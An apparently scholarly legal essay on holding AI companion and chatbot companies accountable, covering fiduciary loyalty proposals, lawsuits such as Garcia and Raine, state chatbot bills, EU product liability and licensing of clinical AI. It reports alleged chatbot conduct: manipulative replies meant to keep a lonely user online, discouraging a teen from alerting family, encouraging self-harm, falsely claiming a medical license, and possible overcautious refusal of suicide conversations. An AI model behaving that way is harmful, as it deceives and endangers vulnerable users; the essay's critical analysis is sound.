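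This goes further than existing law on human counselors, since the pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* had no duty to refer despite their evident concern. Marks is closer to Justice Kaufman's reading of that case, in which claiming competence can create a duty. Character.AI's supposedly licensed Therapist persona would be an easy case for Marks, and the small notice calling its messages fiction would probably not excuse the company. ChatGPT is a harder case because, although the man with the pills treated it as a confidant, Marks distinguishes systems that companies market for a fiduciary's role from systems that users credit with an authority nobody claimed.

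The proposal fills a gap in Ayres and Balkin's work on risky agents. They would hold AI to a fiduciary standard when it does a fiduciary's job but, according to Marks, don't explain when it does. The proposal might also encourage companies to make their chatbots colder, since a chatbot that invites less trust would create fewer duties for the company. That isn't necessarily bad, because a company that doesn't want a therapist's responsibilities shouldn't offer a chatbot that sounds like a therapist. But some users will confide in a cold chatbot anyway, and their protection would depend largely on how much weight courts gave to actual reliance.

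Marks thinks courts could start now, since they have always identified new fiduciary relationships case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation or regulation is needed. They are writing about AI agents, which book, buy and negotiate for people, and they argue that agency law is unlikely to bind an agent's developer because users don't directly control what the developer does.

Courts' reluctance to enforce loyalty against doctors is a reason to side with Genasci Smith and colleagues. But judges declined those claims partly because patients could sue for malpractice instead. Chatbot users can't sue for malpractice, although they can bring negligence and product liability claims. A judge who thought a loyalty claim against a doctor was redundant might not think the same of a claim against an app that isn't licensed to give care.

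### Designing a loyal chatbot

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company that designs its chatbot to seem attentive and understanding takes on a fiduciary's responsibilities. He describes what a loyal chatbot would do. If payday lenders funded the company, the chatbot would disclose this when someone asked about small-business loans. If a user asked Grok about Elon Musk, Grok would warn that its owner might affect its answer. A loyal chatbot would also admit uncertainty and sometimes disagree with the user. The company could still try to keep users engaged, but only as far as this served the users' interests.

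Erickson answers three objections. The first is that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. He replies that chatbots, unlike hammers, imitate the role of an adviser across many parts of a person's life, and that the duty can fall on the companies. The second reply would be enough by itself, because forbidding a company from taking secret payments to influence its chatbot's advice doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot is a tool.

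On feasibility, he points out that law firms and medical offices could also complain that duties to clients are impractical, yet they manage. He also notes that the AI industry has plenty of money. But medicine is a weaker precedent than he assumes, because doctors manage partly because they owe less enforceable loyalty than the label "fiduciary" implies. The comparison does show that professionals can live with specific duties, such as disclosing a financial interest or keeping a secret.

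The third objection is that a loyal chatbot might overrule its users for their own good. Erickson's example is someone who asks for the best vape. He thinks the chatbot should be an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn the person and still answer. It might refuse if the harm were severe, likely or immediate, or if it would fall on other people. He admits that drawing the line would take careful judgment. His approach seems sensible for vapes but is harder to apply when the risky product comes from the chatbot's own company.

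### A companion that profits from loneliness

Ruth, a hypothetical 71-year-old widow, talks to a companion app most evenings. The first hour each day is free, and she pays for any time after that. She stays longer when she is lonely, which earns the company more. At half past ten one night, a few minutes before her free hour ends, she writes that she should go to bed because she has choir rehearsal in the morning.

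| Possible reply | Is it loyal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope the singing goes well." | Yes | It helps her do what she has decided to do |
| "I'll be so lonely without you. Can't you stay a little?" | No | It invents a need and uses her kindness to sell time |
| "I worry that those people don't understand you like I do." | No | It uses concern to put her off other company |
| "You sounded sad earlier. Do you want to talk about it?" | It depends | It could be what she needs, or a way to keep her past the free hour |

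An expression of concern is disloyal when the company uses it to benefit itself in a way that harms the user. Ruth, for example, could lose sleep, money or her place in the choir. Profiting from warmth isn't disloyal in itself. A therapist who charges by the hour earns more from clients who keep coming, and few people would call her sympathy a betrayal for that reason. She would betray a client who was ready to stop if she told him that his leaving would hurt her.

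The fourth reply shows why we can't judge a reply by its wording alone. If Ruth had written at ten o'clock that she didn't see the point of going on, the app would be right to ask about it, and neglectful to wish her a cheerful good night. But asking the same question of everyone whose free hour is about to end is a sales technique.

A company can also be disloyal through what its app leaves out. Suppose the company, during training, penalized replies that tended to end conversations. The app might then never ask Ruth about the choir or suggest that she ring a friend. It would have helped to narrow her life, even though every message was kind and none was false.

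Disclosure would not help Ruth much, even if the app told her at the top of each conversation that the company earns more when she stays. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to use it and somewhere else to go, and Ruth may have nobody else to talk to at half past ten.

Changing how the company makes money might work better. If it charged a flat monthly fee, it would gain nothing by keeping her up that night. But it would still want her to renew, and a user who has dropped her friends is less likely to cancel. A loyal company would have to accept, as a good therapist does, that some customers will leave because they no longer need it.

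Ruth is an adult and can decide for herself whether to talk until midnight, and none of this means that the app should pressure her to leave. On Erickson's view of a fiduciary as an adviser, the app could mention the rehearsal once and then carry on talking.

### How a court could tell

Loyalty seems to depend on motive, and the model that writes the app's replies can't reliably describe its own motives. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

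A chatbot's loyalty is easier to test than a professional's in one respect, though. Nobody can repeat the counselor's Thursday session without the $500 to see whether she would have recommended the other clinic. An expert witness with access to the app could run Ruth's conversation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Suppose that in 40% of the runs where her free hour was about to end, the app asked whether she was sad, but it asked in only 8% of otherwise identical runs where she had plenty of time left. The company would find it hard to explain that difference as concern for her. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents a similar framework for evaluating AI agents by their observable loyalty.

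The company's own records could be even more useful. App companies often try two versions of a feature on different users and keep the one that performs better. Such a test might show that pleading farewells kept people online for 12 more minutes but left them lonelier a month later. If the company kept the feature anyway, a court would not need to know what went on inside the model, because the people who chose the feature knew what it did.

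Usually the evidence would be less clear, because the company may have measured only how long people use the app. If courts punished companies for what they knew, companies would then have a reason not to find out how their users are doing. To avoid this, the duty would have to require them to check on users' well-being as well as their time on the app. Randomized comparisons matter here because lonely people use companion apps more to begin with, so a correlation between use and loneliness would prove little.

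Companies also replace their models often, so the version Ruth talked to might no longer exist by the time she sued. A court would need the company to have kept old versions and records of how it trained them.

### Bills that would require loyalty

North Carolina has considered the most direct version of the duty. Senator Burgin introduced a chatbot bill there in March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). The bill would require chatbots to put users' best interests first, and it was still in committee a year later, according to the Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). It is the only bill labeled "Duty of Loyalty" in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills last updated in June 2026.

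Burgin introduced another bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which the state senate sent to its rules committee in May. It would forbid companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. Companies that offer companionship or emotional support would also have to use reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' psychological well-being ahead of keeping them engaged. Users could not waive their right to sue.

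This bill would clearly cover Ruth's app, but a judge couldn't tell from its definition of best interests whether an evening with the app is good for her. It defines them as the interests affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labor or attention. A duty to prevent all emotional dependence may also be too strict, since some people lean heavily on a therapist for a while and are better for it.

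The bill might also destroy the evidence. It would require chatbots that provide mental health support or mainly handle sensitive personal information to delete messages automatically after 30 days. That protects privacy, but Ruth might take a year to realize what the app had been doing.

Its penalties may be too small as well. An injured user could recover her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Suppose that pleading earned the company an extra $60 a year from each of 100,000 lonely users, or $6 million in total. If each user had one violation to sue over, 6,000 would have to win $1,000 each before damages equaled one year's gain. That is 6% of them, whereas only about 1.5% of the negligently injured patients in the Harvard study filed a claim. Damages would be much higher if a court counted every pleading message separately, and the state's attorney general could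 also sue on residents' behalf. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits could enforce loyalty on their own, because users can't see the breaches and each person's loss is usually small.

Another North Carolina proposal, the General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), would have added a duty of loyalty for chatbots to a different bill, but it was tabled.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on July 21, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill covers AI agents that shop, manage accounts and do similar tasks online for a user. Under a June draft, summarized in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, and nobody could waive this duty. The draft allowed sales commissions as long as the agent did not put its own interests above the user's. The law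 firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the bill's duties could push companies away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. But Ruth's app only talks to her, so it would probably fall outside the bill.

Many other bills follow Halabi's preference for specific rules. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March. Some of the provisions they describe would stop chatbots from simulating loneliness or distress, discouraging breaks, or rewarding people for staying longer. Such a rule would prohibit "I'll be so lonely without you" without any inquiry into Ruth's best interests. Many of these bills protect only minors, but a Virginia bill to curb emotional dependence would cover users of all ages. Public Citizen reports that it passed the state senate and was then carried over to 2027.

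*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for states that treats chatbots as products and doesn't mention loyalty. It would ban companies from using conversations to choose advertisements and from profiling users' personalities beyond what a request requires. Under it, Ruth's app could not classify her as lonely and then target her with its pleading. The app could still plead with every user who tried to say good night, unless she could prove it had injured her. A general duty of loyalty would let her object to the pleading itself.

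## Lawsuits and statutes that make AI companies answerable

A duty of loyalty is still mostly a proposal, so people who sue AI companies rely on older kinds of claims. Suppose ChatGPT told the man with the sleeping pills that it was so sorry and that he didn't have to face this alone, but didn't ask about the pills, give him a crisis number or alert anyone. Suppose he then took the pills on Saturday and survived with permanent injuries. If his counselor had done no more than that, he could sue her for malpractice, but he would need a different kind of claim against OpenAI.

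### What he would have to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and the man could easily prove that the counselor owed him a duty, because he was her client.

An ordinary negligence claim against OpenAI also depends on a duty, which would be much harder to establish. American law doesn't generally require people to rescue strangers, and the pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* had no duty to refer even though they knew about the danger. But someone who undertakes to protect another person must take reasonable care in doing so if that person relies on the undertaking or if carelessness increases the danger. The man could argue that OpenAI undertook to protect suicidal users when it built systems to detect them, and that he stopped looking for help because ChatGPT told him he wasn't alone. OpenAI could answer that a sympathetic sentence isn't an undertaking.

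Under that argument, a company that looks for suicidal messages would risk more liability than one that doesn't. Courts could avoid this problem by basing the duty on how foreseeable the danger was, as Ayres and Balkin suggest.

Product liability requires him to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect injured him. He needs no special relationship with the company, and under strict liability he doesn't have to prove carelessness. A missing safeguard can be a defect, like a missing guard on a power saw. But many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, so the two sides still argue over many of the same points as in a carelessness case.

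Both claims also face an old rule about causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. There are exceptions, including one for defendants who had a duty to prevent the suicide, such as the man's counselor.

Consumer deception laws forbid misleading statements to customers. Private plaintiffs often have to show that they lost money or property as a result, while a state's attorney general usually doesn't. These laws cover a failure to act only if the company had led people to expect the action. If ChatGPT had told the man that it had alerted his sister when it hadn't, he would have a good argument. A statement like "You don't have to face this alone" is probably too vague to support one.

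Unlicensed practice laws forbid people to practice a profession, or claim to be licensed in it, without a license. They don't cover a failure to act, so a chatbot might break such a law by correctly diagnosing the man and getting him to a hospital, but not by wishing him luck. These laws can still help an injured person indirectly, because courts often hold someone who poses as a professional to the professional's standard of care.

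| Claim | Main difference from malpractice | Does it cover doing nothing after a kind reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | He has to establish a duty that a counselor would automatically owe him | Yes, if the court finds a duty |
| Product liability | The issue is the product's design, not a professional's conduct | Yes, if the missing safeguard is a defect |
| Consumer deception | The issue is what the company or chatbot told people | Only if someone promised the action |
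| Unlicensed practice | Usually the state brings it, and care can be good and still illegal | No |

### What the judge decided in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test of these claims. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to treat as true at that stage. She alleged that Setzer talked for months to characters that said they loved him, and also used one that portrayed a licensed therapist. His real therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media for his decline. In his last messages, he told a character that he could come home right then, and it urged him to.

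Garcia's argument about the design is close to premise 2. Researchers had warned that people naturally read fluent text as coming from someone with "accountability for what is said." Garcia alleged that the characters' humanlike manner was a defect because it led her son to give their words too much meaning, though the characters had no such accountability. On this theory, the company is at fault for building a product that displays concern in a way that makes people assume someone is accountable for it. Judge Conway let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, based on this argument and Garcia's allegations about Google's role.

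In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, including the negligence and deception claims, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records by the maker of another app, reports that she treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Her examples of possible defects were the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems.

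This distinction would both help and hurt the man with the pills. The app's lack of any way to alert his sister looks like a defect, while "You don't have to face this alone" looks more like an expression within the app. A product claim may therefore cover the missing alert more easily than the kind words that led him to expect one. Garcia's claim about humanlike design falls somewhere in between, since a character's stutters and typing dots are features that also contribute to its expression.

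The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that this was a mistake, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says the judge was clearly uncomfortable with the question. The criticism has some merit, because in 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Florida treated what therapists say to clients as speech, and it would be odd if the same sentences stopped being speech when a program produced them. But patients can sue therapists for malpractice over what they say, so treating a chatbot's output as speech wouldn't necessarily make its maker immune.

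The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and on October 15 Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice, so she can't bring it again. No higher court will therefore rule on the point in this case. The terms aren't on the docket. Moen reports that three other family suits against the company ended in the same month. The ruling shows that one trial judge thought such claims could be valid if the alleged facts were true, which nobody had to prove.

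### When the company can't pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, three days before Garcia dismissed her case. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction starting from Disney's $20 million bid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement."

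A guarantor has to be able to pay. If the final price were $20 million and all creditors ranked equally, each would get less than 40 cents on the dollar. In practice, secured lenders are paid first, and people with injury claims are usually unsecured. Limited assets also weaken deterrence, because a company worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so a potential $500 million judgment deters it no more than a $20 million one.

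Garcia had also sued Google, which could pay a large judgment. She alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and that its computing services were essential to the app. She also alleged that a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, in which Google licensed the model and rehired the founders, left behind "a shell of a company." Google replied that it neither made nor distributed the app. The judge let the claims against Google go ahead too. If Garcia's account was accurate, a law that made only the deployer answerable would have left users able to sue only the company least able to pay.

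### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. They also alleged that when he wrote about leaving a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and offered itself as the place where someone would really see him. If so, the chatbot's display of concern steered him away from people who could have protected him.

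OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the Raines' son had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true. A counselor who gave a client a crisis number 100 times, and did nothing else as he got worse, would have trouble convincing a court that she had met the standard of care. But the Raines still have to show that OpenAI owed their son something like a counselor's duty. Moen reports that, as of late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

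More families have sued since. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a parent's claim that ChatGPT didn't do enough to prevent a suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, apparently about the same case, says the claim concerns the chatbot's design. The two descriptions are compatible, because a plaintiff who calls the missing help a design flaw can complain about inaction without first proving a duty to rescue. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

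Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT went too far in giving medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a September 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering their daughter off the medication that controlled her seizures. She later died. Both cases are still only allegations.

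Avoiding suits over inaction conflicts less than it seems with avoiding suits over practicing medicine, though OpenAI could fairly raise the concern. Friends and teachers may ask someone about suicidal plans and help them reach a doctor without practicing medicine, and a chatbot that did the same would be doing what the families who complain of inaction wanted. Writing a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug is different, but a company would rarely be sued because its chatbot didn't write one. The hard cases are in between, such as a chatbot that leads a depressed user through weeks of structured exercises.

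State governments are suing too, mostly under consumer protection law. Moen reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and at least six more states did so on October 14, with no rulings yet. Kentucky's attorney general is suing Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes newly unredacted claims that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi couldn't get the app to repeat the behavior after the company added safety measures. Pressure from lawsuits and regulators might have made the app safer, although one journalist's test is weak evidence.

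### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist named Emilie

Pennsylvania has tried to use licensing law to hold an AI company accountable. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes how a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry." He chose a character named Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, Emilie replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a license number, which the state says is not valid for practicing medicine there. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500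 times.

The state's case rests on its Medical Practice Act, which long predates chatbots. Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing laws probably apply to AI tools much as they do to people. The act also allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury, which gives the state a large advantage over a private suit because it can act before a patient is harmed. The state's Shapiro Administration has requested a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The law firm Dechert described the request as still open in a June summary, and the allegations remain unproven.

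The company's best defense is that Emilie is fiction. A user wrote the character, its description reads like the opening of a play, and an actor who plays a doctor on television isn't practicing medicine. But users can describe their symptoms to Emilie and get an answer, which television viewers can't do with the actor. When the investigator asked directly about a license, the chatbot gave a specific false reply that someone who was actually depressed might have believed.

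The false license matters for the argument about backing because it fakes the backing that a real license provides. If anyone or anything can claim to be on a professional register, the claim also becomes less useful to patients of real psychiatrists. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that, after the state had sued, Spotlight PA reporters prompted chatbots on five websites, and chatbots on all five claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical license.

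Character Technologies' bankruptcy probably won't stop the case, since states can usually keep enforcing their regulations against a bankrupt company, though they have to wait with other creditors to collect money. Even a complete victory would only stop the claims, and nobody would have a duty to assess Emilie's users or make a follow-up call.

### What the state statutes do

Legislators have written newer laws for chatbots specifically. They differ in what they require and in who can enforce them.

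| What the law does | Examples | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves therapy for licensed people | Illinois and Nevada (both 2025) | State agencies, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada |
| Bans claims that an AI system is a licensed or qualified professional | California's AB 489; Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026 | Licensing boards in California; the state and injured users in Tennessee |
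| Requires disclosure and a plan for suicidal users | California's SB 243; New York's companion law | Injured users in California; the attorney general in New York |

Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Nevada bars companies from offering AI systems programmed to provide mental health care, or claiming that their systems can provide it.

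Published counts of these laws disagree, partly because people count different things as a ban. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. But Tennessee's SB 1580 forbids companies from advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A company that never made such a claim could still offer a sympathetic chatbot there. A count limited to laws that reserve therapy for humans would leave Tennessee out.

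California's SB 243 comes closest to requiring protective action. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. Users injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If ChatGPT told the man it was so sorry and never mentioned a crisis line, he might have a claim under this law without proving that OpenAI owed him a counselor's duty.

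He would first have to show that ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, think it does in California, because the law there exempts only systems used solely for purposes such as productivity or technical help. They are less sure about New York, where the law exempts systems *primarily* designed and marketed for such purposes. They want ChatGPT covered because general chatbots have been involved in many of the worst cases.

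The duty is also small. Of the steps that the counselor owed the man, SB 243 requires only a version of the referral, which a company can provide by showing a phone number. Even this requirement is useful, because OpenAI's models have sometimes failed to do that much. But a company can comply fully and still leave a user who ignores the number without help.

The disclosure rules probably do less. New York requires companies to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Fraser and colleagues support such reminders because they are easy to provide, but note that people can become intensely attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. A reminder that nobody will check on the man on Saturday might be more useful.

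Private enforcement also has its usual weakness, because lawsuits are expensive, slow and stressful, as Fraser and colleagues point out. California will get some information directly from companies, which must report their protocols and number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The number of referrals won't show how many people needed one and didn't get it.

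### The European Union's new product law

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly classifies software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, a question American courts have not settled. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm, so a user might win compensation for a serious mental illness without any physical injury.

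A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how the company presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. By that test, a chatbot that a company markets as a caring companion might need better safeguards than one it sells for writing software. A warm manner could therefore raise the level of safety the law requires, which roughly fits the argument that displayed concern should be backed by accountability.

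Because the company has most of the evidence, the directive also lets a court order it to disclose that evidence if the injured person has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability.

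This would be an easier claim for the man than negligence in California, but he would still have to convince a court that the missing follow-up was a defect and that it caused what he did on Saturday. The directive provides compensation after people have been hurt, and it doesn't require anyone to call his sister. Products already on the market stay under the older rules unless a company substantially modifies them.

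### Whether banning AI therapy provides a guarantor

Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed people, so patients who see one have someone answerable for their care. The law does little for someone who would have used a therapy app and now confides in ChatGPT instead. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, and a company with a general chatbot can argue that it never offered therapy. State officials might answer that a long exchange about a user's trauma is therapy, whatever the company calls it. Until they win that argument, the law mainly stops companies from calling their chatbots therapy.

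Removing the label serves a purpose, because calling an app a therapist encourages users to assume they have the same legal protections as a professional's clients. But products that use the label also tend to be the ones designed for people in distress. After Illinois passed its law, the therapy app Ash blocked users there and complained that legislators had banned apps like it while leaving general chatbots alone. Ash had an obvious interest in saying this, but the gap it described is real.

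Suppose a ban takes a therapy app away from 1,000 people. Of these, 100 find a counselor, 600 turn to a general chatbot and 300 talk to nobody. The ban has given 100 people someone answerable for their care. Whether it has done good overall depends on how well the app treated the other 900, compared with what they have now. If the app was dangerous, even the 300 who talk to nobody may be better off. If it was reasonably good at spotting emergencies, some of them have lost the only thing that would have prompted them to call for help. These figures are invented, and a legislature would need real ones to know whether its ban was helping.

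The strongest objection to the bans is that people lose this support, and a shortage of human therapists makes the loss worse. The objection is weaker against laws like Tennessee's, because a company can drop a false claim and keep the service running. It is also fairly weak against crisis protocols, which cost little compared with running the chatbot. A state that wanted a guarantor could go further and let companies offer AI therapy only if they accepted a therapist's duties, including the duty to follow up.

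### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think rules about particular harms will always be too narrow, because companies that sell artificial companionship gain a more general power over their users' emotional lives. They propose a general duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests, which overlaps with the proposals for fiduciary duties. Specific rules about age checks and crisis referrals would remain, but following them wouldn't by itself prove that a company had met its duty.

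That last condition matters in the case of the man with the pills. Under SB 243 alone, OpenAI could answer his complaint by pointing out that ChatGPT had shown him a crisis number. But under the general duty, a court could ask why ChatGPT never asked about the pills or offered to help him contact his sister, when both would have been easy and the danger was obvious.

Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance what they were liable for. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and say that similar pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules, which protect companies that comply. They reply that courts already limit open-ended duties with concepts such as reasonableness. That works for counselors, whose standard of care is also open-ended, because courts can compare their conduct with settled professional practice.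 Companion chatbots have no such practice, so judges would be guessing in the early years, and cautious companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse any conversation about suicide.

A regulator could fill some of the gap. Australia's online safety code, which industry wrote and a government commissioner enforces, requires companies to assess risks, accept complaints, employ trust and safety staff and report on compliance each year. Penalties can reach A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues, one of whom has an honorary advisory role with the commissioner, prefer the code to the American laws as a model. They warn, however, that companies may treat it as a box-ticking exercise and that it contains little on unhealthy attachment. Guidance that the regulator and companies revised together could gradually become the professional practice that courts now lack.

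The legal scholar Clare Huntington has suggested adapting rules from family law to companion chatbots. Family law already deals with relationships that people value but that can also hurt them. It sets minimum ages for marriage, protects people from abusive partners and regulates how relationships end. A similar approach could leave adults free to have relationships with chatbots, forbid companies from using a user's attachment to isolate her, and require them to give notice before shutting a companion down or changing its personality.

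Rules about endings cover a harm that crisis protocols do not. Fraser and colleagues describe users who reported emotional loss after OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less intimate, partly to make them safer. A duty that led companies to make abrupt changes could therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect.

The comparison's weakness is that family relationships are between people who can each be hurt, and courts often hesitate to intervene because both have a right to run their own lives. A companion chatbot has no such right, and the company behind it is a seller, whose choices judges have less reason to defer to than a spouse's. Family law may therefore be a better guide to what users need protection from than to how far courts should go in protecting them.

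## Licences, supervising clinicians and insurance for AI systems

Most lawsuits begin after someone gets hurt, and the company may have no money left by the time a court decides. A state could instead make someone accountable before an AI system talks to any patients, by licensing the system much as it licenses a nurse, requiring a clinician to supervise it, or requiring the company to insure it.

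### Licensing a model like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. At the time, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical AI as a device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, this approach works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one job, such as classifying lung lesions. But a generative system may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third party's plug-ins.

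Under the proposal, a model would first take the equivalent of national board exams, then do a supervised "residency" in an accredited health system. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. It would take updated tests every year. A board would hear complaints and could put the model on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for riskier functions, and the developer would be liable for less risky functions that the model performs on its own.

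Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorse the idea, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks unsupervised, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. Utah officials list something similar among their long-term options in *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) were more guarded in their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calling the proposal a clever thought experiment and noting that someone would have to decide who would be responsible and find regulators with enough expertise.

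It is acceptable for a doctor's exam to miss rare faults because one doctor sees a limited number of patients, but every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations with people in distress. An exam of 1,000 cases would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and a residency of 10,000 cases would miss it 37% of the time. If the licensed model then had a million such conversations a year, about 100 people would get the dangerous reply.

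Copying also has the advantage that a developer can correct every copy of a model on the same day. When a board disciplines one counselor for failing to ask about pills, other counselors carry on as before.

For the same reason, the model that a patient talks to in November may not be the one that passed in January. A yearly retest might not catch a harmful update for months. Retesting before every update would prevent that, but it would delay updates that fix faults. A board could let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately and test them within days, while holding back other changes until the updated model passed.

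If a model lost its licence, the developer would lose the sales, which could be a far heavier penalty than any doctor faces. But a board might hesitate to impose it. When a board suspends a doctor, perhaps 1,500 patients have to find another one, whereas if it suspended a model that treated 300,000 people, they would all lose their care at once. The board might reasonably decide that a flawed model was better than none. Developers would probably expect this, so they might take a narrower penalty more seriously, such as losing permission to treat depression, because a board could realistically impose it.

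Under the scheme described in CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working*, developers would get a licence for the base model. That model might pass its exam by asking the man with the sleeping pills how many he has, but whether a person sees his answer depends on the company that runs the app. Bressman and colleagues would have hospital committees check how each system works locally. A consumer app has no such committee, so the company running it would also need a licence, much as states license both nurses and the hospitals that employ them.

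Legislators could also write a licensing law too weak to be useful. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricted what medical AI may do, to stop professions from using safety as an excuse to limit competition. Leland's work on licensing suggests this worry is reasonable. But regulators who need a supermajority to restrict a model will also be slower to act when the danger is real.

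### Authorization as a medical device

FDA authorization permits a manufacturer to sell a product for a stated use. The manufacturer is responsible for the product, has to report serious injuries and malfunctions, and may have to recall it. The FDA can also approve certain future updates in advance, along with the tests the manufacturer will run on them.

The weakness of authorization for chatbots is that it depends largely on what the company says the product is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device. The FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, so a company that sells a chatbot for companionship may never have to apply for authorization, even if depressed people use it in the same way.

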